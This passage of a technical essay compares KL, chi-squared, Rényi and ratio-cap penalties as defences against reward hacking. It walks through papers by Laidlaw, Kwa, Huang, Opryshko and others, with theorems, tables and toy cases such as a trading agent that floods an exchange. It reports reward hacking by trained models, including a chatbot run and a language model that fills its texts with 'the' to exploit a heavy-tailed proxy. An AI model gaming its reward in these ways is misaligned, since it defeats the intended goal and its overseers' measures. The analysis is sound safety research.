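A related worry is that a quantilizer might build a maximizer and let it make the decisions, since this is an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that a quantilizer rarely does this if its reference rarely does. An agent also can't get around the cap by inventing thousands of trivial variants of one harmful plan, because the variants' combined probability can't exceed 1/q times the combined probability that the reference gives them.

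### Whether to cut off the top as well

The actions with the highest scores are the most likely to exploit an error in the score. It therefore seems sensible to leave out the top 1 percent and sample from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile. In the trader's case, this excludes the order flood, so the trader would always trade on price movements, earning 3.3 percent and doing no harm.

But this result depends on knowing which actions are harmful. Suppose instead that trading on price movements is the harmful action, with a harm of 11.1, so that the reference's expected harm is still 1. The agent with the top cut off samples from only 9 percent of the reference's behaviour, so its likelihood ratio rises to 1/0.09. Its expected harm is 11.1, compared with 10 for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer, and it earns less. When the designer knows only the reference's average harm, cutting off the top makes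 both the score and the guarantee worse.

If a designer has evidence that the score becomes less reliable near the top, the best policy may leave out the highest-scoring actions. If the designer knows the exact distribution of the score's errors, it may be best to take one particular action every time, but such calculations can be very sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution. Without this knowledge, always choosing the action at the 99th percentile is no safer than maximizing, because Carey's objection to agents that settle on a single action applies to both.

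### The price in usefulness

The cap reduces the achievable average score by an amount that depends on how scores are distributed. Mroueh proves that if scores under the reference policy follow a bell curve, a policy with a given reverse KL can raise the average score by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. At 4.605 nats, this limit is 3.03 standard deviations, and the 1% quantilizer achieves 2.67, or 88 percent of it. The cap gives up the other 12 percent but lowers the largest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event from 38 percent to 0.01 percent.

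Loosening the cap brings steadily smaller gains:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the reference | Limit on expected harm, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

With these scores, there is little reason to choose a very small q. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the gains from a smaller q are much larger, which makes it more tempting to loosen the cap.

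The cap limits an agent most on tasks that need something the reference almost never does, such as curing a disease that researchers have failed to cure. The limit of δ/q applies to good events as well as bad ones. If ordinary researchers would find the cure in one attempt in a million, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Reverse KL would allow a success rate of 38% at the matched budget, but it would allow an equally rare disaster the same probability, because a constraint that depends only on likelihood ratios sets the same limit for both.

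Supporters of the cap can respond by splitting the work into steps where good choices are more common, although capping each step separately doesn't cap the whole course of action. They can also choose a reference that is already good at the task, such as the behaviour of leading specialists. Otherwise the cap suits tasks where it is enough to do about as well as ordinary people do on their best day in a hundred.

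## The view that chi-squared or Rényi divergence is the better compromise

A ratio cap is hard to check in a trained network, and reverse KL penalizes very rare actions only lightly. Like reverse KL, chi-squared divergence is an average, but it uses the square of the likelihood ratio, so a few very large ratios can dominate it. Its supporters want a penalty that developers can train with and that still penalizes rare actions heavily, without a fixed cap on every action's ratio.

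### The best policy under a chi-squared penalty

Suppose the agent maximizes E_π[U] − β·χ². Moving a little probability onto action a changes the score at the rate U(a) and the penalty at the rate 2β·(t(a) − 1), where t is the likelihood ratio. The difference between these rates must be the same number, λ, for every action that the agent still takes. Hence

t(a) = 1 + (U(a) − λ)/(2β), or zero where this is negative

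Under a chi-squared penalty, the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's rises linearly with the score, whereas under reverse KL it rises exponentially. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the average score under the reference policy as long as no action's probability drops to zero.

Under chi-squared with β = 0.1535, the trader holds the index fund 21 percent of the time, trades on price movements 69 percent and floods the exchange 10 percent. Its expected profit is 2.90 percent, compared with 2.34 percent under reverse KL and 3.37 percent under the ratio cap at the same flood rate. In this example, chi-squared falls between the other two.

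The difference follows from a general rule in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which takes it from earlier work. For an f-divergence penalty, the score of any action the agent still takes equals β·f′(t) plus a constant, where t is the action's likelihood ratio and f′ is the slope of f. The slope therefore determines how much an action's score must increase to raise its ratio further. The table gives the score lead that an action of reference probability 10⁻⁶ needs when all other actions tie.

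| Penalty | Slope f′(t) | Lead needed for 1% | Lead needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1/t | 1.01β | 2β |
| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | 9.2β | 13.8β |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | about 20,000β | about 1,000,000β |

Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with a factor of one half, which would halve the leads in the last row. If the action were a million times rarer, the lead it needs to reach 50 percent probability would double under reverse KL but rise from a million β to a trillion β under chi-squared.

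One drawback of the straight line is that it reaches zero at its lower end. In the earlier example of asking permission, the agent with β = 0.1 still asks occasionally under forward KL and very rarely under reverse KL. Under chi-squared it never asks, and would do so only if β exceeded 0.475.

### The implied ratio cap

If all scores lie within a range R, λ is at least the reference's average score, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/(2β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 6, compared with about 22,000 for reverse KL. At β = 0.001, it is 501, compared with about 10⁴³⁴.

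A fairer comparison uses coefficients that imply the same cap. For a cap of 100, these are 0.217 for reverse KL and 0.00505 for chi-squared. Suppose that 1 percent of the reference policy's actions score 1 and the rest score 0. The agent then chooses high-scoring actions 50 percent of the time under reverse KL and 99 percent of the time under chi-squared, so chi-squared gives up far less of the score for the same guarantee.

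The agent's behavior also changes less under chi-squared when a score turns out higher than the designer expected. If the profit from flooding rises from 4 percent to 14 percent, the coefficients that held flooding to 10 percent now allow a flood rate above 99.9 percent under reverse KL and 41 percent under chi-squared. The increase under chi-squared is still large, and as with reverse KL, the designer can set a fixed cap only by knowing the range of the scores.

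### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Scores can be wrong because developers learned them from too little data. Developers often sample pairs of replies from the reference, ask people which reply in each pair is better, and train on this fixed set. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on these comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a reverse KL penalty, an action's score is β·log t plus a constant, so DPO can use the policy's own ratios in place of the scores.

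Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log t in this formula with t + log t. The only change is this one line, which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and reverse KL together. The chi-squared part limits large ratios, and the KL part keeps every ratio above zero, which the method needs because an action's score can't be recovered from a ratio of zero. The largest ratio under the combined penalty is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor.

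The change reduces how much data a developer needs. To come within ε of the true score of a chosen policy, χPO needs a number of labelled pairs proportional to (1 + χ²)/ε², where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference. The factor 1 + χ² is 100 for the 1% quantilizer and a million for a policy that always takes a one-in-a-million action. With DPO, the requirement depends on the hardest policy to learn about that the network could represent, even if the developer only wants to match an easy one. But the number of pairs χPO needs also grows exponentially with the range of the scores, and the best β depends on the chosen policy's χ². A developer who sets β without knowing χ² needs data proportional to (1 + χ²)².

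In an example with four actions, the reference takes a safe action, whose true score is ½, half the time. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs, and a fourth action with a true score of 0 takes up the remaining probability. One rare action has a true score of 1 and the other 0, but the data may well contain neither, so the learner can confuse them. If it does, and n is 1,000, a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.072 leads the agent to take the rare action that is truly worth 0 half the time. A chi-squared penalty with the same β reduces this to 0.27 percent, and the agent almost always takes the safe action.

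Doubling the KL coefficient undoes most of this damage. The probability of the worthless rare action falls to 3 percent, and the average true score rises from 0.25 to 0.47, compared with 0.499 under chi-squared. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complex case in which every KL coefficient does badly.

χPO's guarantee assumes that people's preferences reflect the true score. If the people comparing two trading plans don't know that one plan could crash the market, neither collecting more comparisons nor using χPO will correct the score.

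### A guarantee for a proxy that correlates with the true objective

Laidlaw and colleagues allow the proxy to be wrong in ways that more data can't correct, as long as its correlation r with the true objective is positive under the reference policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy that does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. This definition excludes scores that were never reasonable proxies and policies that are mediocre but still better than the reference.

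Let V be the true objective, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the two scores under the reference. Their main theorem is

(E_π[V] − E_ρ[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (E_π[U] − E_ρ[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

When the agent acts repeatedly, the averages and χ² are computed from occupancy measures. The left side is the true improvement over the reference. The right side contains the proxy's improvement minus a penalty for departing from the reference, so a designer with an estimate of r can calculate it without observing V.

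The proof rescales both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Let e be the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true objective. Under the reference, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Under the agent's policy, its mean is E_ρ[(t − 1)·e], which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the standard deviation of e under the reference times √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

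The guarantee runs out quickly as the agent moves away from the reference. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy's scores follow a bell curve:

| Policy | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | Deduction | Guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the top half | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Sample from the top tenth | 1.75 | 1.80 | None |
| 1% quantilizer | 2.67 | 5.97 | None |

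Despite the factor 1/r, a weaker correlation lowers the largest gain the theorem can guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.5√χ² at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.1√χ² at 0.2. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they also construct an environment in which some policy improves both scores but the theorem never guarantees an improvement. In these environments, much of the variation in the proxy comes from the starting situation, which the agent can't control.

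A designer can estimate r well only if the sample includes the harms that matter. Suppose U has a standard deviation of 1, and V equals U except that one action in a million does a million units of harm, whatever its score. The true correlation is then about 0.001. A designer who examines 10,000 of the reference policy's actions has a 99 percent chance of seeing no harm, and in that case would estimate a correlation of 1. The rule for the coefficient, σ_U√(1 − r²), would then give zero, which removes the penalty.

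### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL with chi-squared, and penalties on single actions with penalties on occupancy. Besides the traffic and insulin simulators, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes and a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. They also trained a small chatbot on the scores of a weak reward model and judged it with a much larger reward model.

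Occupancy has no simple formula, so they trained a discriminator network to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
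|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.32 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

(For the tomatoes, the paper's summary gives 6.86 for KL on occupancy, but its full results include a coefficient that reached 7.32.)

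Applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions usually helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the insulin task, the first change improved the result by about 25,000 and the second by about 1,000. Chi-squared did better than KL on occupancy in all four environments where occupancy differs from actions, but the gap was large only in the tomato grid. When the penalty compared only the states the agent visited, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

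A theorem in the same paper supports the preference for occupancy. For any f-divergence between action distributions, and any scaling of it, there is an environment in which a policy raises the penalized score but lowers the true reward. In the proof's example, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving to a bad state it can never leave. The agent doubles this chance, which hardly changes its action probabilities but greatly changes where it spends its time.

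The best coefficient in each case was chosen by comparing true rewards, which a designer normally can't observe, so the number of coefficients that work matters more than how well the best one does. In the chatbot task, chi-squared improved on the reference at five of the nine coefficients tested, while KL did so at two. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, the chatbot's win rate against the reference with the best KL coefficient ranged from 12 to 54 percent across runs, because one run ended in reward hacking. With chi-squared it stayed between 52 and 54 percent.

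The chatbot result is weaker evidence against reverse KL than it looks. The researchers added log t + 1/t − 1 directly to the training loss as the KL penalty, and t + 1/t − 2 as the chi-squared penalty. Averaged over the agent's own samples, the gradient of the first is the gradient of forward KL, as with the GRPO estimate described earlier, and the gradient of the second is that of forward KL plus half that of chi-squared. The trial therefore mostly shows that adding chi-squared to forward KL helps.

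A trained policy can also do worse than the theorem guarantees. A coefficient of σ_U is large enough for any positive correlation, so a policy that maximizes the penalized score can't do worse than the reference. But in the insulin task, the policy trained with this coefficient and a chi-squared penalty on occupancy scored −113,300, while the reference scored −72,600. Errors in the discriminator or the training process probably caused this.

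### Whether any penalty strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, doubt that a suitable coefficient always exists. They propose a rival method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it, so they had an interest in the result. They compared three policies in four gridworlds. The cautious policy, which served as the reference, trained only in a version of the task without the opportunity to cheat. The hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and the desired policy on the true one. They asked whether any coefficient would give the desired policy the highest penalized score of the three.

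Such a coefficient has to be small enough for the desired policy to beat the cautious one, and usually also large enough for it to beat the hacking one. Write J for a policy's proxy score and D for its divergence from the reference, with subscripts O for the desired policy, H for the hacking policy and F for the cautious one. If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the desired one, the coefficient must satisfy

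(J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) < β < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

If the hacking policy scores higher and is also closer to the reference, no coefficient works. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which a coefficient worked. The "soft" policies choose actions at random but favor valuable ones, and the "greedy" policies take a random action 5 percent of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
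|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, √χ² | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Greedy, KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch gives the agent a reward of 10 for each rock, although the true objective penalizes rocks and rewards diamonds by 1. The gain from cheating was so large that no coefficient worked for either divergence.

The test is stricter than what Laidlaw and colleagues promise, because their theorem is meant to prevent results worse than the reference, not to find the ideal policy. The test also compares only three policies, while an agent that maximizes the penalized score might choose a fourth that improves on the reference without cheating.

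Whether the penalty uses χ² or its square root matters here too. Suppose the trader's desired policy is to trade on price movements every month, and the hacking policy is to flood the exchange every month. With the original profits, coefficients between 0.10 and 0.65 work for √χ², and those between 0.32 and 0.86 work for KL. If flooding earns 14 percent, no coefficient works for either penalty. A penalty on χ² itself, which Opryshko and colleagues did not test, still works with coefficients between 0.120 and 0.194, because it penalizes the hacking policy's larger departure far more.

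The two papers' tomato grid experiments gave opposite impressions partly because they used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs by training on the true reward and adding a 10 percent chance of a random action, so an excellent policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference that was still far from optimal. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy can keep an agent from cheating while it improves on a nearly good reference, but it works less well when the desired behaviour is far from the reference.

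### The Rényi order as a dial

A designer who finds chi-squared too lenient can raise the order α of the Rényi divergence. Limiting this divergence is equivalent to limiting E_ρ[t^α]. The best policy under that limit has a ratio proportional to (U(a) − λ)^(1/(α − 1)), or zero where U(a) is below λ. At order 2 the ratio above λ is linear in U(a), as under chi-squared. At order 3 it is proportional to the square root of U(a) − λ, and at higher orders the curve is flatter still. As the order approaches infinity, every action with U(a) above λ gets the same ratio, as in a quantilizer.

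The next table uses a budget of log 100, or 4.605 nats, which is the smallest budget that allows the 1% quantilizer at every order. The last column, calculated separately, shows the trader's expected profit when each constraint is strict enough to limit flooding to 10 percent.

| Order | Largest probability of a 10⁻⁶ event | Largest ratio for a 10⁻⁶ event | Largest ratio for a 10⁻¹² event | Trader's profit |
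|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reverse KL) | 38% | 381,000 | 184 billion | 2.34% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 43,000 | 430 million | 2.66% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1.0% | 9,950 | 9.95 million | 2.90% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 2,150 | 215,000 | 3.11% |
| 10 | 0.025% | 251 | 1,000 | 3.31% |
| Infinity (ratio cap) | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 3.37% |

Most of the protection comes from the first small increases in the Rényi order. Moving from 1 to 2 cuts the limit on a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 38, while moving from 10 to the cap cuts it by a factor of only 2.5. In the trader's case, a higher order also raises profit at a given flood rate, because the agent wastes less of its allowance on holding the index fund.

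How close a given order comes to the cap depends on how rare the event is. For an order α of at least 2, the largest probability the agent can give the event is approximately (100δ)^((α − 1)/α), where δ is the event's reference probability. To stay within a factor of two of the cap, the designer needs an order of about 13 for a one-in-a-million event and about 33 for a one-in-a-trillion event. A designer who can't estimate δ therefore can't tell which order is high enough.

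Higher orders are also harder to measure. In the earlier example, where a network produces one text 10 million times as often as the reference, that text alone adds 100 to chi-squared, more than the 1% quantilizer's total limit of 99. But a check of 1,000 replies would probably miss the text, and the estimate of chi-squared would then be far too low. Laidlaw and colleagues had the opposite problem at order 2, where extreme outputs from the discriminator made training unstable. They limited the penalty any one action could receive, and left out the top and bottom 1 percent of values when estimating chi-squared. Without the limit on penalties, training broke down with numerical errors. But both changes weaken the penalty for very large ratios, and that penalty is the main reason to prefer chi-squared to reverse KL.

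## Whether hidden costs are heavy-tailed

The limits on a rare event's probability restrict only how often the agent causes harm, but expected harm also depends on how bad the event is. If some of the reference's rarest actions have enormous hidden costs, even a tiny probability of taking them can add a lot of expected harm. Expected harm therefore depends on the *tail* of the hidden cost, meaning how quickly costs become less likely under the reference as they get larger. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

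### What each constraint assumes about costs

A likelihood-ratio cap keeps expected cost at or below 1/q times the reference policy's, so the designer only has to assume that the reference policy's expected cost is finite.

For chi-squared, we use the fact that the likelihood ratio t averages 1 under the reference, which gives

E_π[c] − E_ρ[c] = E_ρ[(t − 1) · (c − E_ρ[c])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations. Hence

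E_π[c] ≤ E_ρ[c] + √(χ² · Var_ρ(c))

This inequality is useful only if the cost has finite variance under the reference. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it to limit how far a reward model's errors can mislead an agent, and Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also depends on it.

For reverse KL, we can reuse the identity that gave the exponential policy, with the cost c in place of the score and any positive number b in place of β:

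E_π[c] − b·KL(π‖ρ) = b·log E_ρ[exp(c/b)] − b·KL(π‖π_c)

Here π_c is the policy proportional to ρ·exp(c/b). The last divergence is never negative, so

E_π[c] ≤ b·KL(π‖ρ) + b·log E_ρ[exp(c/b)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every b, so a designer can pick the b that gives the lowest limit. But if the cost is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(c/b) is infinite for every b, so the inequality gives no limit.

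A forward KL budget of B lets the agent raise an action's probability to about 1 − e^(−B), however rare it is under the reference. Expected cost is therefore bounded only if no action can cost more than some maximum M. When the most costly actions are rare under the reference, the bound is about M·(1 − e^(−B)).

The next table compares the constraints for three hidden costs that all average 3 under the reference. The budgets are matched to the 1% quantilizer, with 4.605 nats for both KL directions. Each entry is the largest expected cost a policy within the budget can have.

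| Constraint | Exponential tail, Pr(c > x) = e^(−x/3) | Stretched tail, Pr(c > x) = e^(−√(x/1.5)) | Power law, Pr(c > x) = x^(−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 16.8 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Chi-squared | 17.7 | 55.7 | No limit |
| Reverse KL | 22.9 | No limit | No limit |
| Forward KL | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If costs have an exponential tail, a designer loses little by choosing reverse KL, because its limit is only about a third higher than the cap's. Chi-squared is most useful when the tail is stretched, because it does almost as well as the cap while reverse KL gives no finite limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for rewards with tails of this kind, bounding the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 puts a finite limit on how far a policy can raise the average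 reward. The theorem doesn't cover power laws.

Strictly speaking, no real cost is heavy-tailed, because there is always a largest possible harm. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can produce only finitely many texts of a given length. They count a distribution as heavy-tailed if it looks that way up to sufficiently large values. A maximum harm makes every limit in the table finite, but not necessarily small. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million event, the loss could not exceed 10⁶ units, but reverse KL still allowed an expected harm of 381,000 units.

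### Costs that follow a power law

Under the power law in the last column, a cost 100 times larger is 1,000 times rarer. The variance is infinite, and costs above any level x average 3x.

Suppose the agent takes actions that cost more than 10⁶ with probability 10⁻⁴, whereas the reference takes them with probability 10⁻⁹, and the agent otherwise follows the reference. Those actions cost 3 × 10⁶ on average, so the agent's expected cost rises by about 300, from 3 to 303. The reverse KL is 10⁻⁴ · (log 10⁵ − 1), or about 0.001 nats, which is less than 1/4000 of the 4.605-nat budget.

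The agent could also add 300 to its expected cost with more extreme actions, by giving a probability of 100/x to costs above x:

| Costs above | Agent's probability | Likelihood ratio | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵ | 0.00105 | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 0.000013 | 1 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 0.000000002 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL and chi-squared both fall towards zero as the actions become more extreme, even though the added harm is the same in every row. Only the likelihood ratio rises. Capping that ratio at 100 rules out all four policies. The most harmful policy the cap allows takes only the 1 percent of the reference's actions with the highest hidden costs. Those costs are all above 21.5 and average about 65.

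A designer who would rather limit an average than impose a cap would need a Rényi order above 3. At order α, the argument used for chi-squared requires the reference's average of c^(α/(α − 1)) to be finite, which for this power law is true only when α is above 3. With a budget of log 100 at order 4, the expected cost can't exceed 164. But how high the order must be depends on the tail's exponent, so a designer has to know the exponent to choose the order.

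### A penalty as a game against an adversary

Brekelmans and colleagues offer another way to see which hidden costs a penalty covers. They treat the penalty as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imagined adversary then changes the scores. The adversary lowers the score of each action a by an amount Δ(a), which may be negative, and the agent receives E_π[U − Δ]. For a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β, the adversary's changes must satisfy

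E_ρ[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

This forces the adversary to raise the scores of some actions to lower others. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the agent's expected score against the worst-case adversary is exactly its penalized score, E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖ρ). An agent that maximizes the penalized score therefore chooses the policy that does best against this adversary.

The adversary's best move is Δ(a) = β·log(π(a)/ρ(a)). Against the trader with β = 1, it raises the score of the index fund by 0.69, lowers the score of trading on price movements by 1.61, and lowers the score of flooding the exchange by 2.30. All three strategies then score 1.69, so the trader can't gain by changing how often it uses each one. In general, the adversary gives the same score to every action that the best policy uses.

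The constraint also limits how much harm the penalty can cover. No single term ρ(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β) can exceed 1, so the adversary can lower the score of one action by at most β·log(1/ρ(a)). For flooding the exchange, this limit is 4.6, but the harm from a crash was 100. To cover that harm, β would have to be at least 21.7, and the trader would then do little except copy the reference. If a hidden cost is heavy-tailed, no value of β is large enough, because E_ρ[exp(c/β)] is infinite for every β.

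The adversary can take away much more under a chi-squared penalty, because the amount grows in proportion to the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm.

### How a heavy-tailed error defeats reverse KL

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error, and prove six theorems about what happens when an agent optimizes U.

*Theorem 1* concerns any heavy-tailed distribution of scores under the reference. For any target average M and any budget above zero, however small, some policy has an average score above M and stays within the reverse KL budget. The proof uses the same construction as the table above. Choose a threshold x and give a probability of g/x to scores above it, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. These scores are all above x, so they add at least about g to the average. The reverse KL is roughly

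(g/x) · log(1/Pr(U > x))

If Pr(U > x) fell exponentially, log(1/Pr(U > x)) would grow in proportion to x and the divergence would approach a positive constant. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks to zero as x rises. The designer can't prevent this by choosing a smaller budget.

When the tails are light, by contrast, *Theorem 2* shows that a limit on reverse KL also limits the average score, and that this average approaches the reference policy's as the divergence approaches zero.

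*Theorem 3* extends the first result to language models, which choose one word at a time. The proof reweights whole texts by their scores, then finds the next-word probabilities that produce the new distribution. This works because, in language-model training, adding a word has a predictable effect and the score depends only on the finished text.

Together these theorems imply that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can raise the proxy score without limit while its reverse KL shrinks to zero. Its true value then approaches the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

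The result means only that optimization produces no gain in true value, not that it causes a disaster, as the name suggests. If true losses are light-tailed as well as true gains, Theorem 2 implies that a policy with almost no reverse KL can't do much worse than the reference either. A disaster requires heavy-tailed harm, like the power-law costs above, and a score that gives the agent a reason to cause it.

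*Theorem 4* shows that weakening the reverse KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. Because exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), independence means that the best policy favours outcomes with high true value just as strongly as it would if the score had no error.

These results show which policies exist or are optimal, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues did see a version of the problem in training when they fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a score with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training adjusted the penalty to keep reverse KL near a target, but the model still ended up writing texts made up largely of "the", with proxy scores above a billion. Limiting the size of the scores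 would have prevented this.

### Choosing only high-scoring actions

The remaining two theorems apply to quantilizers. They describe the expected true value of an outcome drawn from the reference, given that its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold is the same as using a smaller q.

Theorem 5 assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a heavier tail, along with some further technical conditions. It shows that as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected outcomes falls back to the reference's average. A very large U is almost always caused by one extreme error, which gives no information about V because the two are independent. Theorem 6 shows that when the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit.

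A ratio cap limits how much harm the agent can do, but doesn't guarantee any benefit. When error is heavy-tailed, a quantilizer with a very small q has a weak guarantee against harm and produces almost no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, which also caps the likelihood ratio, at n. They drew true values and errors from various distributions and varied n from 1 to 65,536. When the error followed a bell curve, true value kept rising with n. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true value peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, true value never rose clearly above zero. A designer who suspects heavy-tailed errors has a reason to keep the cap strict even if harm is not a concern.

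Light tails don't guarantee a gain if the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the score is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where the error is normally distributed with a variance of 4. Very high scores then nearly always come from errors on ordinary outcomes. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected true value as the score threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because the best outcomes in that range are still the most likely to pass a high threshold. Either way, the gain stays modest however strongly the agent optimizes.

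### An agent that only has to reach a target

A satisficing agent is not necessarily safer than one that maximizes its score. Suppose it must reach a certain expected score while staying as close as possible to the reference in reverse KL. If scores are heavy-tailed, the easiest way to do this is to copy the reference almost all the time and, with a tiny probability, pursue an extreme outcome.

Suppose the scores follow the power law used above, with an average of 3, and the target is 6. The agent can reach the target by giving a probability of one in a million to scores above a million, for a divergence from the reference of about 0.000006 nats. Giving a probability of one in a billion to scores above a billion reduces the divergence to about 0.000000009 nats. There is no best policy, because the agent can always get closer to the reference by relying on a smaller chance of even higher scores.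 If scores have a maximum, the agent puts most of the extra probability near it.

An agent that minimizes chi-squared behaves the same way here. An agent that minimizes the largest likelihood ratio instead reaches the target by choosing from the best 35 percent of the reference's actions, and no ratio exceeds 2.8.

Whether the gamble is dangerous depends on what produces extreme scores. For a trader, a profit thousands of times larger than normal may require something that breaks the market. The designer could set a target such as earning at least 2 percent in nine months out of ten, so that one enormous profit counts no more than an adequate one. Limiting the *expected* score is not enough, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an agent rewarded for a bounded function of its expected score, minus a KL penalty, can still earn nearly the full reward from rare extreme outcomes.

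Limiting the score of each outcome also has a drawback. For example, a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses count only up to a fixed size has no extra incentive to avoid a loss far beyond that size.

### What researchers have measured

The evidence so far comes mainly from reward models, and most of it suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

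| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Close to a bell curve |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Heavier than a bell curve, otherwise ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat | Close to a bell curve |

The last row is the most relevant, because a working language model is a more realistic reference than random words. The search described earlier also suggests light tails, since the very improbable text it found scored only slightly above average.

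Zhang and colleagues likewise report that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. When they trained a language model on these rewards with a KL penalty, its scores from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores rose and then levelled off. Every run used the same coefficient, which makes the penalty stricter at higher orders, so the comparison somewhat favours the higher orders. The change in rewards would not have affected a quantilizer, which depends only on how the rewards are ranked.

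In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and the rewards became heavier-tailed under KL penalties than under Rényi penalties. Tails that look light at the start of training may become heavier as it continues.

Hsu and colleagues scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found reward distributions ranging from light-tailed to heavy-tailed. But they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their result shows that the distribution of scores varies greatly from prompt to prompt, not that rewards have the unbounded extremes that the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart require.

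These studies all measured scores, but the choice of constraint depends on hidden costs. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too. This argument works for errors that raise the score, but not for harms that the score ignores. For example, the trader's profits range only from 1 to 4 percent, however much a crash would cost everyone else.

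### Evidence that would settle the question

A designer would need to measure harm at several levels of rarity to tell which kind of tail the costs have. If the tail is exponential, each tenfold increase in rarity *adds* a fixed amount to the cost, 6.9 in the example above. Under the power law, it *multiplies* the cost by 4.6. Some fields have long enough records of losses to distinguish the two. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, which counts against relying on reverse KL for a real trading agent.

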